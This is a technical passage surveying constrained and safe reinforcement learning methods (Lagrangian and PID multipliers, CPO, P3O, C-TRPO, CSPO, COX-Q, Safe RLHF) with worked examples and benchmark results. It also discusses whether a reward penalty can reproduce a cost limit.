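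Rare events make this delay longer. In the rover experiment, λ started at 0.6 with a step size of 0.000025. A crash counts as 1, so raising λ by 0.1 takes at least 4,000 crashes. The designer does not have to guess the right penalty, but the algorithm needs collisions to find it.

Tessler and colleagues also compared RCPO with fixed weights on six simulated robots whose average motor torque had to stay below 25% of the maximum. A weight of 0.1 was too small for a swimming robot, which used 32.8%, and too large for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, which used only 13.9% and earned no reward. RCPO brought the swimmer to 24% with a reward of 72.7, and the runner to 26.7% with a reward of 1,547. With RCPO, three of the six robots finished slightly above the limit. The right weight clearly differs between robots, but the comparison favors RCPO because the only fixed weights above zero were 0.00001,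 0.1 and 100, and a weight between these might have done as well.

### Why the cost oscillates

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often PPO-Lagrangian exceeds its cost limit during training. Simulated robots incurred costs for moving too fast, with a cost limit of 25. The average cost exceeded that limit at 38.7% of the logged updates for the four-legged Ant robot and at 41.7% for the two-legged Walker2d. In the main comparison, PPO-Lagrangian still finished within the limit, with average costs of 22.5 for Ant and 13.5 for Walker2d.

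To see why, suppose the robot at the fork changes its behaviour gradually, as a neural network does, and takes the short route with probability p. Each update changes p by η(2 − 5λ), where η is the policy's step size and 2 − 5λ is the short route's advantage at the current price. The price changes by α(5p − 1).

Suppose p starts at 0.2, which puts the cost exactly at the limit, and λ starts at 0. With λ at 0, the short route is more attractive, so p rises. This takes the cost above the limit, so λ rises too. When λ passes 0.4, p starts to fall, but λ keeps rising because the cost is still above the limit. λ peaks at 0.8, just as p returns to 0.2, and this high price then pushes p below 0.2. If α is four times η and both are small, p swings between 0 and 0.4 indefinitely, and the cost swings between 0 and 2. The price peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost.

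Stooke and colleagues found the same quarter-cycle lag in a simulated four-legged robot learning to press buttons among hazards. They saw oscillation or overshoot in most environments they tried. Engineers know this pattern from integral control, in which a controller responds only to accumulated error. The ordinary multiplier update is integral control because λ is a running total of past excess costs.

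### Damping the price

The remedy of Stooke and colleagues is a PID controller, a standard device in engineering that adds a proportional and a derivative term to the integral one. With Δ = J_C − d, the price becomes

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·(running total of Δ) + K_D·(latest rise in J_C)),

where the three constants K set the strength of each term. Setting K_P and K_D to zero recovers the ordinary method.

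The proportional term responds to the present excess, so the price jumps as soon as the cost does and drops again when the cost falls. At the fork, it works like friction. If β is its strength and primes denote rates of change over training, then

p″ = −25ηα(p − 0.2) − 25ηβp′.

The first term on the right pulls p towards 0.2, like a spring. The ordinary method has only this term, so p swings around 0.2 and never settles. Adding the proportional term introduces the second term on the right, which opposes any movement of p and makes the swings die out.

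The derivative term responds when the cost rises, even if the cost is still below the limit. If the cost rises from 0.6 to 0.9 under a limit of 1, the other two terms still push the price down, but the derivative term pushes it up. The derivative term is zero when the cost falls, so it never discourages an improvement.

In tests with the four-legged robot, proportional control reduced most of the oscillations to the level of random noise while keeping returns high. Raising the step size of the ordinary method also removed the oscillations, but λ then jumped between extremes and returns fell. Adding the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot and made the cost approach the limit more slowly.

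The right price also depends on the scale of the reward. If the fork's returns were 100 and 80 instead of 10 and 8, the routes would tie at λ = 4, and a controller tuned for 0.4 would take far too long to reach 4. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescale the cost's contribution to each policy update so that reward and cost have equal influence at λ = 1. With this rescaling, multiplying all rewards by 0.1 or by 10 barely changed training.

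Later comparisons are less favourable to PID control. *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a different safety method, found no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary multiplier, even after considerable tuning. On a task with a simulated car, the average cost was 13.7 with PID control and 16.7 without it, but the cost that only one episode in a hundred exceeded was 83 with PID control and 64 without it.

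*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to set the price on eight tasks, with two cost limits per task. The fixed weight came from a sweep of 25 values between 0.1 and 10. The table shows how often the cost at the end of training, averaged over ten runs, was within the limit.

| Price | Within the limit |
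|---|---|
| Best fixed weight from the sweep | 9 of 16 |
| Ordinary multiplier update | 12 of 16 |
| PID control | 9 of 16 |

No method was consistently best, even on a single task. Several misses were tiny, such as a cost of 25.35 against a limit of 25, but PID control also reached 27.5 on a navigation task with a limit of 10. Spoor and colleagues tried only one PID configuration, so these results are weak evidence of how well PID control can perform. That configuration had no derivative term, and its proportional constant was 0.0001, so the proportional term raised λ by only 0.0025 when the cost was 25 over the limit. The fixed weights did no better, although the sweep used 250 training runs for each task. On one task with a limit of 25, the chosen weight gave an average cost of 4.8. Individual runs varied so much that Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter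 limit than the one they want.

### Charging before the limit

Structural Dual Adaptation (SDLA), a method from Yu and colleagues, does something similar automatically. It addresses a weakness in the Lagrangian itself, in which the λ that minimises it for a fixed policy jumps from zero to the highest allowed value when the cost rises above the limit. The ordinary update softens this jump by moving λ a little at a time, which causes the delay. SDLA instead computes a new λ from each batch of experience, using a formula that rises smoothly.

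In the simple case where every episode has the same cost c, the formula reduces to

λ = β(2c − d), or zero if that is negative.

Here β is a constant that sets how steeply the price rises, not the proportional strength above. With the default β of 0.1 and a limit of 25, the price is zero up to a cost of 12.5, then rises to 1.5 at a cost of 20 and 2.5 at the limit. When episodes differ, the formula gives extra weight to the costs of the episodes with the highest return after a deduction for cost.

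With SDLA, the share of updates above the limit fell from 38.7% to 6.7% for Ant and from 41.7% to 13.0% for Walker2d. Ant's final reward was almost the same as with PPO-Lagrangian. But the price moved more, by about 0.09 per update for Ant compared with 0.0075.

Penalizing cost before it reaches the limit explains part of the improvement. For Ant, a variant that applied the penalty only above the limit exceeded the limit at 52.9% of updates. A variant that applied it from half the limit, but without SDLA's adaptation to the current cost, exceeded the limit at 24.8%. For a swimming robot, starting the penalty early made little difference (77.9% and 74.1%), and only the full method reduced the share much, to 27.1%.

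The drawback is that the final cost may no longer match d. On one task in HASARD, a set of video-game environments, SDLA incurred a cost of 12.8 against a limit of 50, though it also earned the highest reward of the methods compared. Yu and colleagues prove that SDLA can reach the exact constrained optimum, but only if β matches a value that depends on the optimal λ, and a designer who already knew that λ would not need SDLA.

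*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also aims for a faster response. Its controller treats unexplained changes in cost as a disturbance, estimates that disturbance and adjusts λ to compensate. The ordinary and PID updates are special cases of its formula.

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses limits that apply separately in each state. A single λ gives cost the same weight in every state, so this method uses a neural network to set a multiplier for each one. The network makes oscillation worse, partly because a high multiplier at a hazard can also raise the multipliers of safe states nearby. The method adds a penalty that responds immediately to violations to compensate for the multiplier's slow adjustment.

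### One score for a whole response

A multiplier can enforce a limit even when the cost arrives only once per episode, as the fine-tuning of language models shows. Developers often fine-tune these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict their preferences, then train the language model to score highly on it. If a single score covers both helpfulness and harm, someone must decide in advance how much helpfulness to give up for a given reduction in harm.

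*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated helpfulness from harmlessness. Crowdworkers ranked responses separately on each quality and labelled every response safe or unsafe. A reward model learned the helpfulness ranking, and a cost model learned from the harmlessness ranking and the safety labels. The labels set the cost model's zero point, so harmful responses should score above zero and harmless ones below.

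An episode is one response, and each step adds a token, a word or part of a word. The cost model scores the finished response, so its cost is zero at every token except the last. (Each token also carries a small penalty for drifting from the original model, which the algorithm splits between reward and cost.) The constraint requires the average score to be no higher than 0 in the first round of training and no higher than −3 in the next two. The price follows

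ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(average cost − limit),

which keeps it positive. With α at 0.04 and λ at 1, an average cost 2 points above the limit raises λ by about 8%.

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. After three rounds, the share of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also rated the final model as more helpful. The multiplier doesn't account for all of this improvement, because the later rounds also added new human labels and prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. A comparison within the first round isolates its effect better by replacing the multiplier with each of seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the multiplier, according to GPT-4's judgements.

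Sparse costs cause less trouble here than they do for a robot that rarely collides. Each response receives its cost at only one token, but every response is scored, and about half of the original model's responses were harmful. Training can therefore adjust the price after each batch without waiting for a rare accident. But the limit applies to the cost model's scores, and in the third round that model was wrong about whether a response was safe for about 14% of test responses.

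The limit also applies to an average, so safe responses can offset a harmful one. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this problem "safety compensation". For example, if nine responses score −1 and one harmful response scores +6, the average is −0.3, which satisfies a limit of 0.

Several successors change the constraint or how they enforce it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) keeps the separate reward and cost models but requires the limit to hold with high probability. This is stricter than checking that the measured average cost is under the limit. If the limit is 0 and a sample of responses has an average cost of −0.1 with a standard error of 0.1, the true average could plausibly be above 0, and a test at 95% confidence would reject the model.

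*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the original multiplier update to models that handle images as well as text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the trained model unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates its response.

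## How do constrained methods control cost at every policy update?

An adjustable penalty weight rises only after the cost has exceeded its limit. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) instead predicts a new policy's cost before adopting the policy. At each update, it searches for the change that most improves the return while keeping the predicted cost within the limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as the first general-purpose algorithm to guarantee that a neural-network policy stays within its cost limit, or close to it, throughout training.

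### Predicting the cost of an untried policy

CPO has to make its prediction from trips that the robot took under its current policy, π. The cost critic supplies the cost advantage of each action, A_C(s, a), which is the extra future cost of taking that action once and then going back to π. For a new policy π′,

J_C(π′) = J_C(π) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ),

where the average is over the states and actions that π′ would meet, with less weight on later ones.

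The algorithm can use the trips recorded under π to account for the different actions π′ would choose. If π′ would choose an action twice as often as π in some state, the algorithm gives each recorded use of that action there double weight. But π′ may also reach states that π never visited, and the trips have no data about those. CPO averages over the recorded states anyway, so the formula is an approximation.

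Suppose a car drives parallel to a wall, 1 metre away, and incurs a cost whenever it is within 0.3 metres of the wall. Moving 0.1 metres closer once and then driving parallel again adds no cost, so the cost advantage of steering towards the wall is zero. The approximation therefore predicts no extra cost for a policy that steers this way at every step, even though the car would reach the costly zone after about seven steps.

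The prediction is reliable only for policies close to the current one, so CPO limits how far one update can go. It measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The trust region contains every policy whose average KL divergence from the current one is at most δ, which Achiam and colleagues set to 0.01. CPO looks for the policy in this region with the highest predicted return, subject to

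J_C(π) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d,

where the average now uses the recorded states.

### One update, step by step

A policy network has thousands of parameters, so CPO simplifies the problem. Let x be the change in the parameters. For small changes, the predicted return and cost are nearly linear in x, and the KL divergence is nearly quadratic. The problem becomes

maximise g·x subject to J_C(π) − d + b·x ≤ 0 and ½ x·Hx ≤ δ.

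Here g and b are the gradients of return and cost, and H describes how quickly the KL divergence grows in each direction. The trust region is an ellipsoid around the current parameters, and the cost constraint cuts off the part where the predicted cost exceeds the limit.

The best change has the form

x = H⁻¹(g − λb)/μ,

where λ is the price on cost and μ is a price on moving away from the current policy. CPO therefore has to find only two numbers instead of thousands, and with a single cost there is a formula for both. It calculates λ afresh at every update instead of adjusting the previous value.

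Suppose the cost limit at the fork is again 1, so p, the probability of taking the short route, can be at most 0.2. If p starts at 0.1, the trust region lets it rise to about 0.142 in the first update and 0.192 in the second. The cost limit has no effect on these updates, so λ is 0. In the third, the trust region would let p rise to about 0.248, for a cost of 1.24, but the cost constraint stops it at 0.2. λ is then 0.4, the value at which the two routes tie. The ordinary multiplier kept moving above and below this value. CPO finds it in a single update because the fork is the robot's only decision, so the cost prediction is exact.

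With a real network, the linear and quadratic approximations can be slightly wrong. CPO therefore checks the proposed change against the recorded trips. If the predicted cost or the KL divergence is too high, CPO shrinks the change and checks again. This procedure, called a line search, doesn't collect any new trips, so it can't detect costs in states that the old policy never visited.

Sometimes no policy in the trust region meets the limit, for example after an earlier prediction was wrong. CPO then ignores the reward and makes the change that reduces the predicted cost most:

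x = −√(2δ/(b·H⁻¹b)) × H⁻¹b.

If the robot started at p = 0.5, with an average cost of 2.5, four of these recovery steps would lower p to about 0.23. An ordinary update would then meet the limit by lowering p to 0.2.

### How strong is the guarantee?

Achiam and colleagues proved that after an exact solution of the trust-region problem, the new policy's cost is at most

d + √(2δ)·γε/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the bound allows the cost to exceed the limit by about 140. If each step costs at most 1, even an agent that is in danger at every step forever has a discounted cost of only 100. The bound therefore rules out nothing in this case.

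The bound is loose because it contains the factor 1/(1 − γ) twice. One comes from adding up future costs, and the other arises because a small change in behaviour at every step can take the agent further and further from where the old policy would have gone. Reducing the allowed excess from 140 to 1 would require a δ about 20,000 times smaller, which would make training extremely slow.

Achiam and colleagues derived an update that keeps every policy within the limit if the first one is. It adds to the predicted cost a safety margin that grows with the KL divergence. But they expected its steps to be too small when γ is close to 1, so they used the trust region instead. In their experiments, γ was 0.995, which raises the allowed excess to about 563 for the same ε, while the limits were between 0.1 and 10. CPO also estimates these averages from samples, which adds errors that the bound doesn't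 account for. The evidence for CPO therefore has to come from experiments.

### Smoothing a sparse cost

To allow for these errors, Achiam and colleagues made the cost stricter. The original cost was 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. They trained a small network to predict the probability that the agent would enter an unsafe state within the next 5 to 20 steps, depending on the task, and added this probability to the cost. A safe step with a predicted 30% chance of leading to an unsafe state would then cost 0.3, even if the agent never entered that state.

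This cost shaping turns a sudden cost into one that rises gradually as danger approaches. It resembles the fear model of Lipton and colleagues, except that its prediction counts towards a limit instead of having a fixed weight in the reward. The shaped cost is never lower than the original, so keeping it under the limit leaves a safety margin. In experiments by Achiam and colleagues, CPO came close to meeting the original limit without shaping, and shaping corrected almost all of the remaining error.

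### The 2017 experiments

In the Circle task, a simulated robot earns rewards for running round a large circle but incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside a narrow strip through the middle. For the simplest robot, a moving point, the circle has a radius of 15 and the strip extends 2.5 on either side of the centre. In the Gather task, apples give a reward of 10 and bombs incur a cost of 1, so costs come only from single events. If the Ant robot falls over in this task, it loses 10 points of reward and the episode ends, so its version combines a one-off penalty with a cost limit.

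Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a primal-dual baseline that used the same trust region but learned its penalty weight with the ordinary multiplier update. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit in every task, and with the point robot it followed the limit almost exactly. The baseline usually ended within the limit but often exceeded it during training. In the Circle task, the baseline's Ant robot kept roughly to the limit until it learned to run, at around update 350, when its cost began to rise faster than the multiplier could adjust.

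Starting the multiplier at 1,000 instead of 0 kept the point robot within its limits but greatly reduced its return. CPO has no multiplier to tune, but with the more complex robots, Achiam and colleagues had to reduce the weight on distant costs when they estimated cost advantages. Otherwise, CPO overestimated the cost gradient and took unsafe steps.

### Penalising only the excess

CPO did less well in later comparisons. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested it on versions of the same tasks with higher limits. Its average cost was 57.7 against a limit of 50 with Ant in the Circle task, and 0.73 against a limit of 0.5 with the point robot in the Gather task. They suggest that CPO exceeded the limits possibly because of its approximations.

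Their own method, P3O, replaces the constraint with a penalty that applies only above the limit. At each update, it maximises

predicted return − κ × max(0, predicted cost − d),

where κ is a constant. It limits the size of each update in the same way as PPO, so it doesn't need H, a separate recovery step or a first policy that is already safe.

Zhang and colleagues proved that a finite κ gives the same solution as the constraint if κ is at least as large as the constraint's multiplier λ. At the fork, λ is 0.4. With κ = 0.5, each extra unit of probability on the short route adds 2 points of return and, above the limit, subtracts 2.5. The robot therefore raises p only to 0.2, where the cost reaches the limit. If the penalty of 0.5 applied to all cost instead, it would always outweigh the extra return, and the robot would never take the short route.

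A larger κ leaves the ideal solution unchanged but magnifies errors in the predicted cost. Zhang and colleagues found that rescaling the advantages to a standard range let them use one value of κ for different tasks. P3O had an average cost of 46.2 with Ant and 0.51 with the point robot, slightly above the limit of 0.5. Its returns were 254 and 4.57, compared with 214 and 3.11 for CPO. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within both limits but had lower returns than P3O, at 190 and 3.49.

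P3O's penalty has no effect until the predicted cost exceeds the limit. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a variant, IP3O, that also gives the agent a small incentive to reduce its cost below the limit. If z is the predicted cost minus the limit, the penalty is proportional to

z when z ≥ 0, and α(exp(z/α) − 1) when z < 0.

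The incentive to reduce cost weakens as the cost falls, so the agent gains little from being extremely cautious. With α = 0.5, the penalty weight on cost is 37% of its full value when the cost is half a unit below the limit, and about 2% when it is two units below.

At the fork, not every sufficiently large penalty preserves the constrained solution, contrary to what Hazra and colleagues state. With a penalty factor of 0.5 and α = 0.5, the best average cost is about 0.89 instead of 1. With a factor of 2, it is about 0.2, so the robot hardly uses the short route. The designer therefore has to choose the factor more carefully than with P3O.

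In tests with a cost limit of 25, IP3O had the fewest violations overall in two of three groups of simulated tasks and slightly more than the best method in the third. In two running tasks, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 increased rewards but led to frequent violations.

### Slowing down before the limit

*Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2024) attributes CPO's oscillation around its cost limit to noisy estimates of cost advantages and to a cost constraint that has no effect on an update until the policy is close to the limit.

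Their method, C-TRPO, changes how the trust region measures distance. Let m be the current margin, the limit minus the average cost, and let m′ be the margin after the update. In one version, C-TRPO adds this term to the KL divergence:

β(m/m′ − 1 − ln(m/m′)).

The term is zero if the margin stays the same, and it grows without bound as the new margin approaches zero, so the trust region contains only safe policies. With β = 1 and δ = 0.01, one update can use up at most about 13% of the remaining margin. At the fork, one update could raise a robot's average cost from 0.5 to at most about 0.56, whereas CPO would raise it to 0.71.

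With exact costs and a safe starting policy, C-TRPO would never exceed the limit. In practice, like CPO, it has to estimate the new policy's cost from old data, so the policy can still become unsafe. When that happens, Milosevic and colleagues use a recovery step that only reduces cost.

### Getting back under the limit

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, concentrate on what happens after a violation. CSPO keeps an ordinary multiplier but temporarily raises the price while the policy is over the limit. The effective price is

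λ + α × max(0, predicted cost − d)/‖b‖²,

where ‖b‖ is the length of the cost gradient and α is between 0 and 1. Dividing by ‖b‖² takes account of how sensitive the cost is to the policy's parameters. When a small change to the parameters has a large effect on cost, a strong correction could overshoot. When the effect is small, the policy needs a stronger correction to get back under the limit.

If the robot at the fork has p = 0.4, its average cost is 2, and the shortest way back to the limit is to reduce p by 0.2. With α = 0.85, CSPO's correction is meant to cover 85% of that distance, which would bring p to 0.23. The extra weight on cost disappears once the policy is within the limit, so it doesn't change the solution to the constrained problem.

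Belouadah and colleagues compared 12 methods under a cost limit of 25 on tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. The table shows the average return and, in brackets, the average cost near the end of training. The averages leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

| Task | CPO | C-TRPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,056 (19.6) | 3,043 (18.0) | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,232 (24.5) |
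| Humanoid | 6,213 (18.3) | 5,451 (15.9) | 6,415 (25.5) | 6,497 (18.0) |
| Hopper | 1,639 (28.1) | 1,597 (23.2) | 607 (22.6) | 1,692 (7.1) |
| PointGoal | 22.6 (26.9) | 19.3 (24.8) | 21.8 (22.0) | 23.8 (23.7) |
| PointButton | 7.0 (25.0) | 6.5 (28.9) | 9.1 (24.1) | 10.2 (24.4) |
| CarGoal | 26.7 (27.4) | 23.1 (28.3) | 27.7 (26.8) | 27.1 (24.0) |
| CarButton | 0.9 (33.3) | 0.7 (34.8) | 0.5 (25.8) | 0.7 (23.4) |

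In the three running tasks, robots incur costs for moving too fast. In the four navigation tasks, they have to avoid hazards on the way to a goal or a button, so costs are sparser. C-TRPO met the limit in all the running tasks but in only one navigation task, evidently because its reshaped trust region couldn't make up for poor cost estimates.

CSPO met the limit in every task, but did not always have the highest return. On HalfCheetah, which is not in the table, C-TRPO had a return of 2,749 and CSPO 2,008, both within the limit. Belouadah and colleagues chose α separately for running and navigation, which may have given CSPO an advantage over methods that used the same settings throughout. They warn that CSPO depends on accurate cost gradients, and that these gradients can become noisy when costs are sparse.

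As intended, CSPO was more cautious where cost was more sensitive to the parameters. On Humanoid, it took about 6 rounds of training to get back under the cost limit in the most sensitive cases and about 2 in the least sensitive. Return hardly changed during recovery in either case.

### Reusing old experience safely

All the methods above learn from trips taken under the current policy and then discard those trips. Off-policy methods reuse old trips many times, so they need much less new experience. But they often collect data with a policy that explores more than the one they are training, and a limit on the trained policy doesn't automatically apply to the one collecting data. They also tend to underestimate costs, because training favours actions that the cost critic has mistakenly rated as safe.

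*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) addresses both problems with a method called COX-Q. When the predicted cost is within the limit, the agent explores actions that might bring a higher reward, but only as far as the cost critic's prediction stays within the limit. If the limit is 10, the predicted cost is 6 and an exploratory change would add 8, the agent makes only half the change, which brings the predicted cost to 10. When the predicted cost is over the limit, the agent explores only in directions that should neither raise the cost nor lower the reward.

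COX-Q counters underestimation of future costs by training several critics that each predict a range of possible costs. It then combines their predictions and discards the lowest ones.

Li and colleagues tested COX-Q in simulated traffic, where a collision, leaving the road or a serious traffic violation each had a cost of 10. The table compares COX-Q with CAL, an earlier method that estimates costs cautiously, and with ORAC, which explores optimistically without limiting the cost of exploration. Li and colleagues gave ORAC the same type of critics as COX-Q, so the comparison between those two mainly reflects how they explore. Unsafe events in training are collisions and departures from the road.

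| Scenario | Method | Collisions in 2,000 test drives | Unsafe events in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | CAL | 186 | 1,544 |
| | ORAC | 97 | 3,215 |
| | COX-Q | 99 | 1,665 |
| Intersection | CAL | 23 | 739 |
| | ORAC | 18 | 3,589 |
| | COX-Q | 12 | 1,123 |
| T-junction | CAL | 36 | 1,675 |
| | ORAC | 28 | 3,837 |
| | COX-Q | 21 | 1,794 |

COX-Q had far fewer accidents in training than ORAC and about as many or fewer in tests. ORAC's low number of collisions when overtaking is misleading because ORAC ran out of time on 887 of those drives. CAL was safer than COX-Q during training but collided more often afterwards. Li and colleagues trained each method only once per scenario, so small differences may be due to chance.

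All of these policies far exceeded the cost limit of 0.01, which would allow about one unsafe event per 1,000 drives if discounting is ignored. At the intersection, COX-Q had 12 collisions and left the road twice in 2,000 drives, seven times that rate.

In navigation tasks with sparse costs, limiting exploration made little difference. The critics underestimated the cost early in training, and the agent exceeded its cost limit in both training and tests. Limiting exploration can't prevent a collision that the critic fails to predict. Li and colleagues conclude that underestimated cost, not exploration, is the main obstacle when costs are sparse.

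*SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) changes only how an off-policy algorithm trains its policy. For each replayed state, the cost critic predicts the cost of the action the current policy would choose. If that cost is over the limit, the algorithm tries small random changes to the action and looks for one that reduces the excess cost while staying close to the original action. Training then pulls the policy towards that safer action.

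A separate multiplier sets the strength of this pull. It rises whenever the algorithm finds a safer action and, unlike an ordinary multiplier, never falls. The pull therefore returns at full strength as soon as the policy exceeds the limit again.

With a cost limit of 25, adding SGPC to a standard off-policy algorithm with a multiplier raised the Walker2d robot's return from 921 to 2,831 and reduced its average cost from 27.1 to 1.5. In CarGoal, the cost fell from 25.9 to 13.0, but the return also fell from 34.8 to 31.8. With the same amount of experience, CPO had a return of 1,520 and a cost of 44.9 on Walker2d. Liu and colleagues note that CPO was still improving on several tasks and might need more experience to reach its best performance.

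Some episodes exceeded the cost limit even though the average cost was below it. In PointGoal, the same SGPC algorithm had an average cost of 12.6 over 500 test episodes, with a standard deviation of 16.7. The standard deviation could not be that high unless some episodes had a cost above the limit of 25.

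## Can a penalty in the reward reproduce a cost limit?

A fixed penalty can reproduce a cost limit of zero, but usually not a limit that allows some risk. If the designer accepts a small collision risk, the best policy often takes the risky option on only some trips, and no fixed penalty makes that policy the only optimal one. The main workaround is to let the agent observe how much cost it has already incurred.

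### A collision as a cost

Suppose a collision costs 1 and ends the episode, and costs are undiscounted. Each trip then costs 1 if the robot collides and 0 otherwise, so the cumulative cost, which is an average over trips, equals the probability of a collision. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, used this fact to turn a limit on risk into an ordinary cost limit. They thought it inappropriate for a chemical plant's return, which measures yield, to include the cost of an explosion that could kill people.

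The cost equals the probability of a collision only if an episode can contain at most one collision. If the robot continues after a collision, the cumulative cost is the expected number of collisions per episode. A robot that collides in 1% of episodes, but hits three things in each of those episodes, has a cost of 0.03.

Discounting also breaks the equality. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 200 counts as only 0.13 of a collision. If every collision happened that late, a policy could collide on 3.7% of trips and still meet a discounted limit of 0.5%. The discounted risk can never exceed the true risk, so any error from discounting makes a policy look safer than it is. In one version of their algorithm, Geibel and Wysotzki therefore used the discounted risk for learning but compared the true risk with the limit.

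The gap can be larger for a robot that works continuously. Suppose it spends 500 safe steps moving into a dangerous area and then stays there forever, at a cost of 1 per step. Its discounted cost is about 0.66, which meets a limit of 1, but its long-run average cost is 1 per step, the highest possible. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) gives this mismatch as a reason to limit the long-run average directly.

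### A limit that no penalty selects

In the fork example, suppose the designer accepts a collision on at most 0.5% of trips. If the robot takes the short route with probability p, its collision risk is 0.02p and its return is 8 + 2p. The limit keeps p at or below 0.25, so the best policy takes the short route on a quarter of trips and has a return of 8.5.

Now replace the limit with a penalty P for each collision. The robot's expected return becomes

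8 + p(2 − 0.02P).

This is a straight line in p, so the best value of p is at one end of its range unless the line is flat.

| Signal | Share of short trips | Collision risk | Return before penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 0.5% | 25% | 0.5% | 8.5 |
| Penalty below 100 | 100% | 2% | 10 |
| Penalty of exactly 100 | Any | 0% to 2% | 8 to 10 |
| Penalty above 100 | 0% | 0% | 8 |

At P = 100 every policy is equally good, including the right one and the one that always takes the short route and collides four times as often as the designer allows. The critical penalty doesn't depend on the limit. If the designer accepted a risk of 1% instead, the robot should take the short route on half of its trips, but the routes would still tie at P = 100.

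Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm in effect searches through penalties. It maximises

ξ × return − risk,

where ξ is a weight that starts at zero, so that only risk matters, and rises until the risk from some starting state exceeds the limit. When return and risk have the same discount factor, this is equivalent to a penalty of 1/ξ for each failure, so the search starts with an infinite penalty and lowers it. They tested it on a grid of 36 squares, 11 of them dangerous, where 21% of moves went in the wrong direction. With a risk limit of 13%, the policy with the highest return broke the limit from two squares. The search stopped at ξ = 0.64, a penalty of about 1.6, with a policy that met the limit from every safe square.

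For efficiency and predictability, they considered only policies that always choose the same action in a given state. At the fork, their search would select the long route until the penalty fell to 100, then switch to the short route, which breaks the limit. The final policy would therefore take the long route, with a return of 8, half a point below the best.

### Strong duality gives the return but not the policy

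Let g again be the Lagrangian's highest value at a given penalty P. Strong duality means that the lowest value of g equals the best return within the limit. At the fork, with a collision limit of 0.5%, g is lowest at P = 100, where it equals 8 + 0.005 × 100 = 8.5. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) point out in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that strong duality holds for constrained reinforcement learning in general, provided some policy meets the limits with room to spare, even though the problem lacks the convexity that usually guarantees it.

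A designer who finds the right penalty learns how high the return can be within the cost limit. Every policy that solves the constrained problem also maximises the penalised return at that penalty. But policies that don't solve it can reach the same maximum, so an algorithm that maximises the penalised return may stop at one of them.

Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has two actions. One keeps it where it is and earns nothing. The other leads to failure, with a reward of 1 after one step and a penalty of p after two. The discount factor is 0.1 and the limit on discounted risk is 0.01. In their simplified calculation, which counts a single choice, an agent that picks the second action with probability θ has a discounted risk of 0.1θ. The best policy therefore has θ = 0.1. The penalised return is

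0.1θ(1 − 0.1p),

and at p = 10 it is zero for every θ. An agent trained with this penalty might never fail or always fail, and both would count as optimal. The example also shows how much discounting can hide, because the policy that meets the limit of 0.01 fails 10% of the time.

If the limit is zero, the tie no longer matters, because the constraint rules out the second action and any penalty above 10 makes the agent avoid it. A large penalty can remove an option just as a limit of zero does, but a positive limit requires the agent to use an option in a particular proportion.

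### Why one reward is not enough

Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives a general argument that doesn't depend on the numbers at the fork. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single reward. If every solution to a constrained problem involves choosing at random, merging reward and cost into one number doesn't solve it. The merged problem is an ordinary MDP, so its maximum can also be reached by a policy without randomness, which doesn't solve the constrained problem.

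His example has two states, left and right. An agent that starts on the left can stay, for no reward, or move right, which adds 1 to the reward but subtracts 1 from a second score. An agent that starts on the right has to stay there, which adds 1 to both. Only the first step counts, and the average second score must not be negative. Suppose the agent starts on the left 80% of the time. Always staying gives an average reward of 0.2, and always moving breaks the constraint. The best policy moves in a quarter of the starts on the left, for an average reward of 0.4.

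If the agent started on the left only 60% of the time, it should move two-thirds of the time. The correct behaviour in one state therefore depends on how often the agent starts in the other. Likewise, if half of all deliveries used a risk-free road that bypassed the fork, a limit of 0.5% across all deliveries would let the robot take the short route on half of its trips through the fork instead of a quarter.

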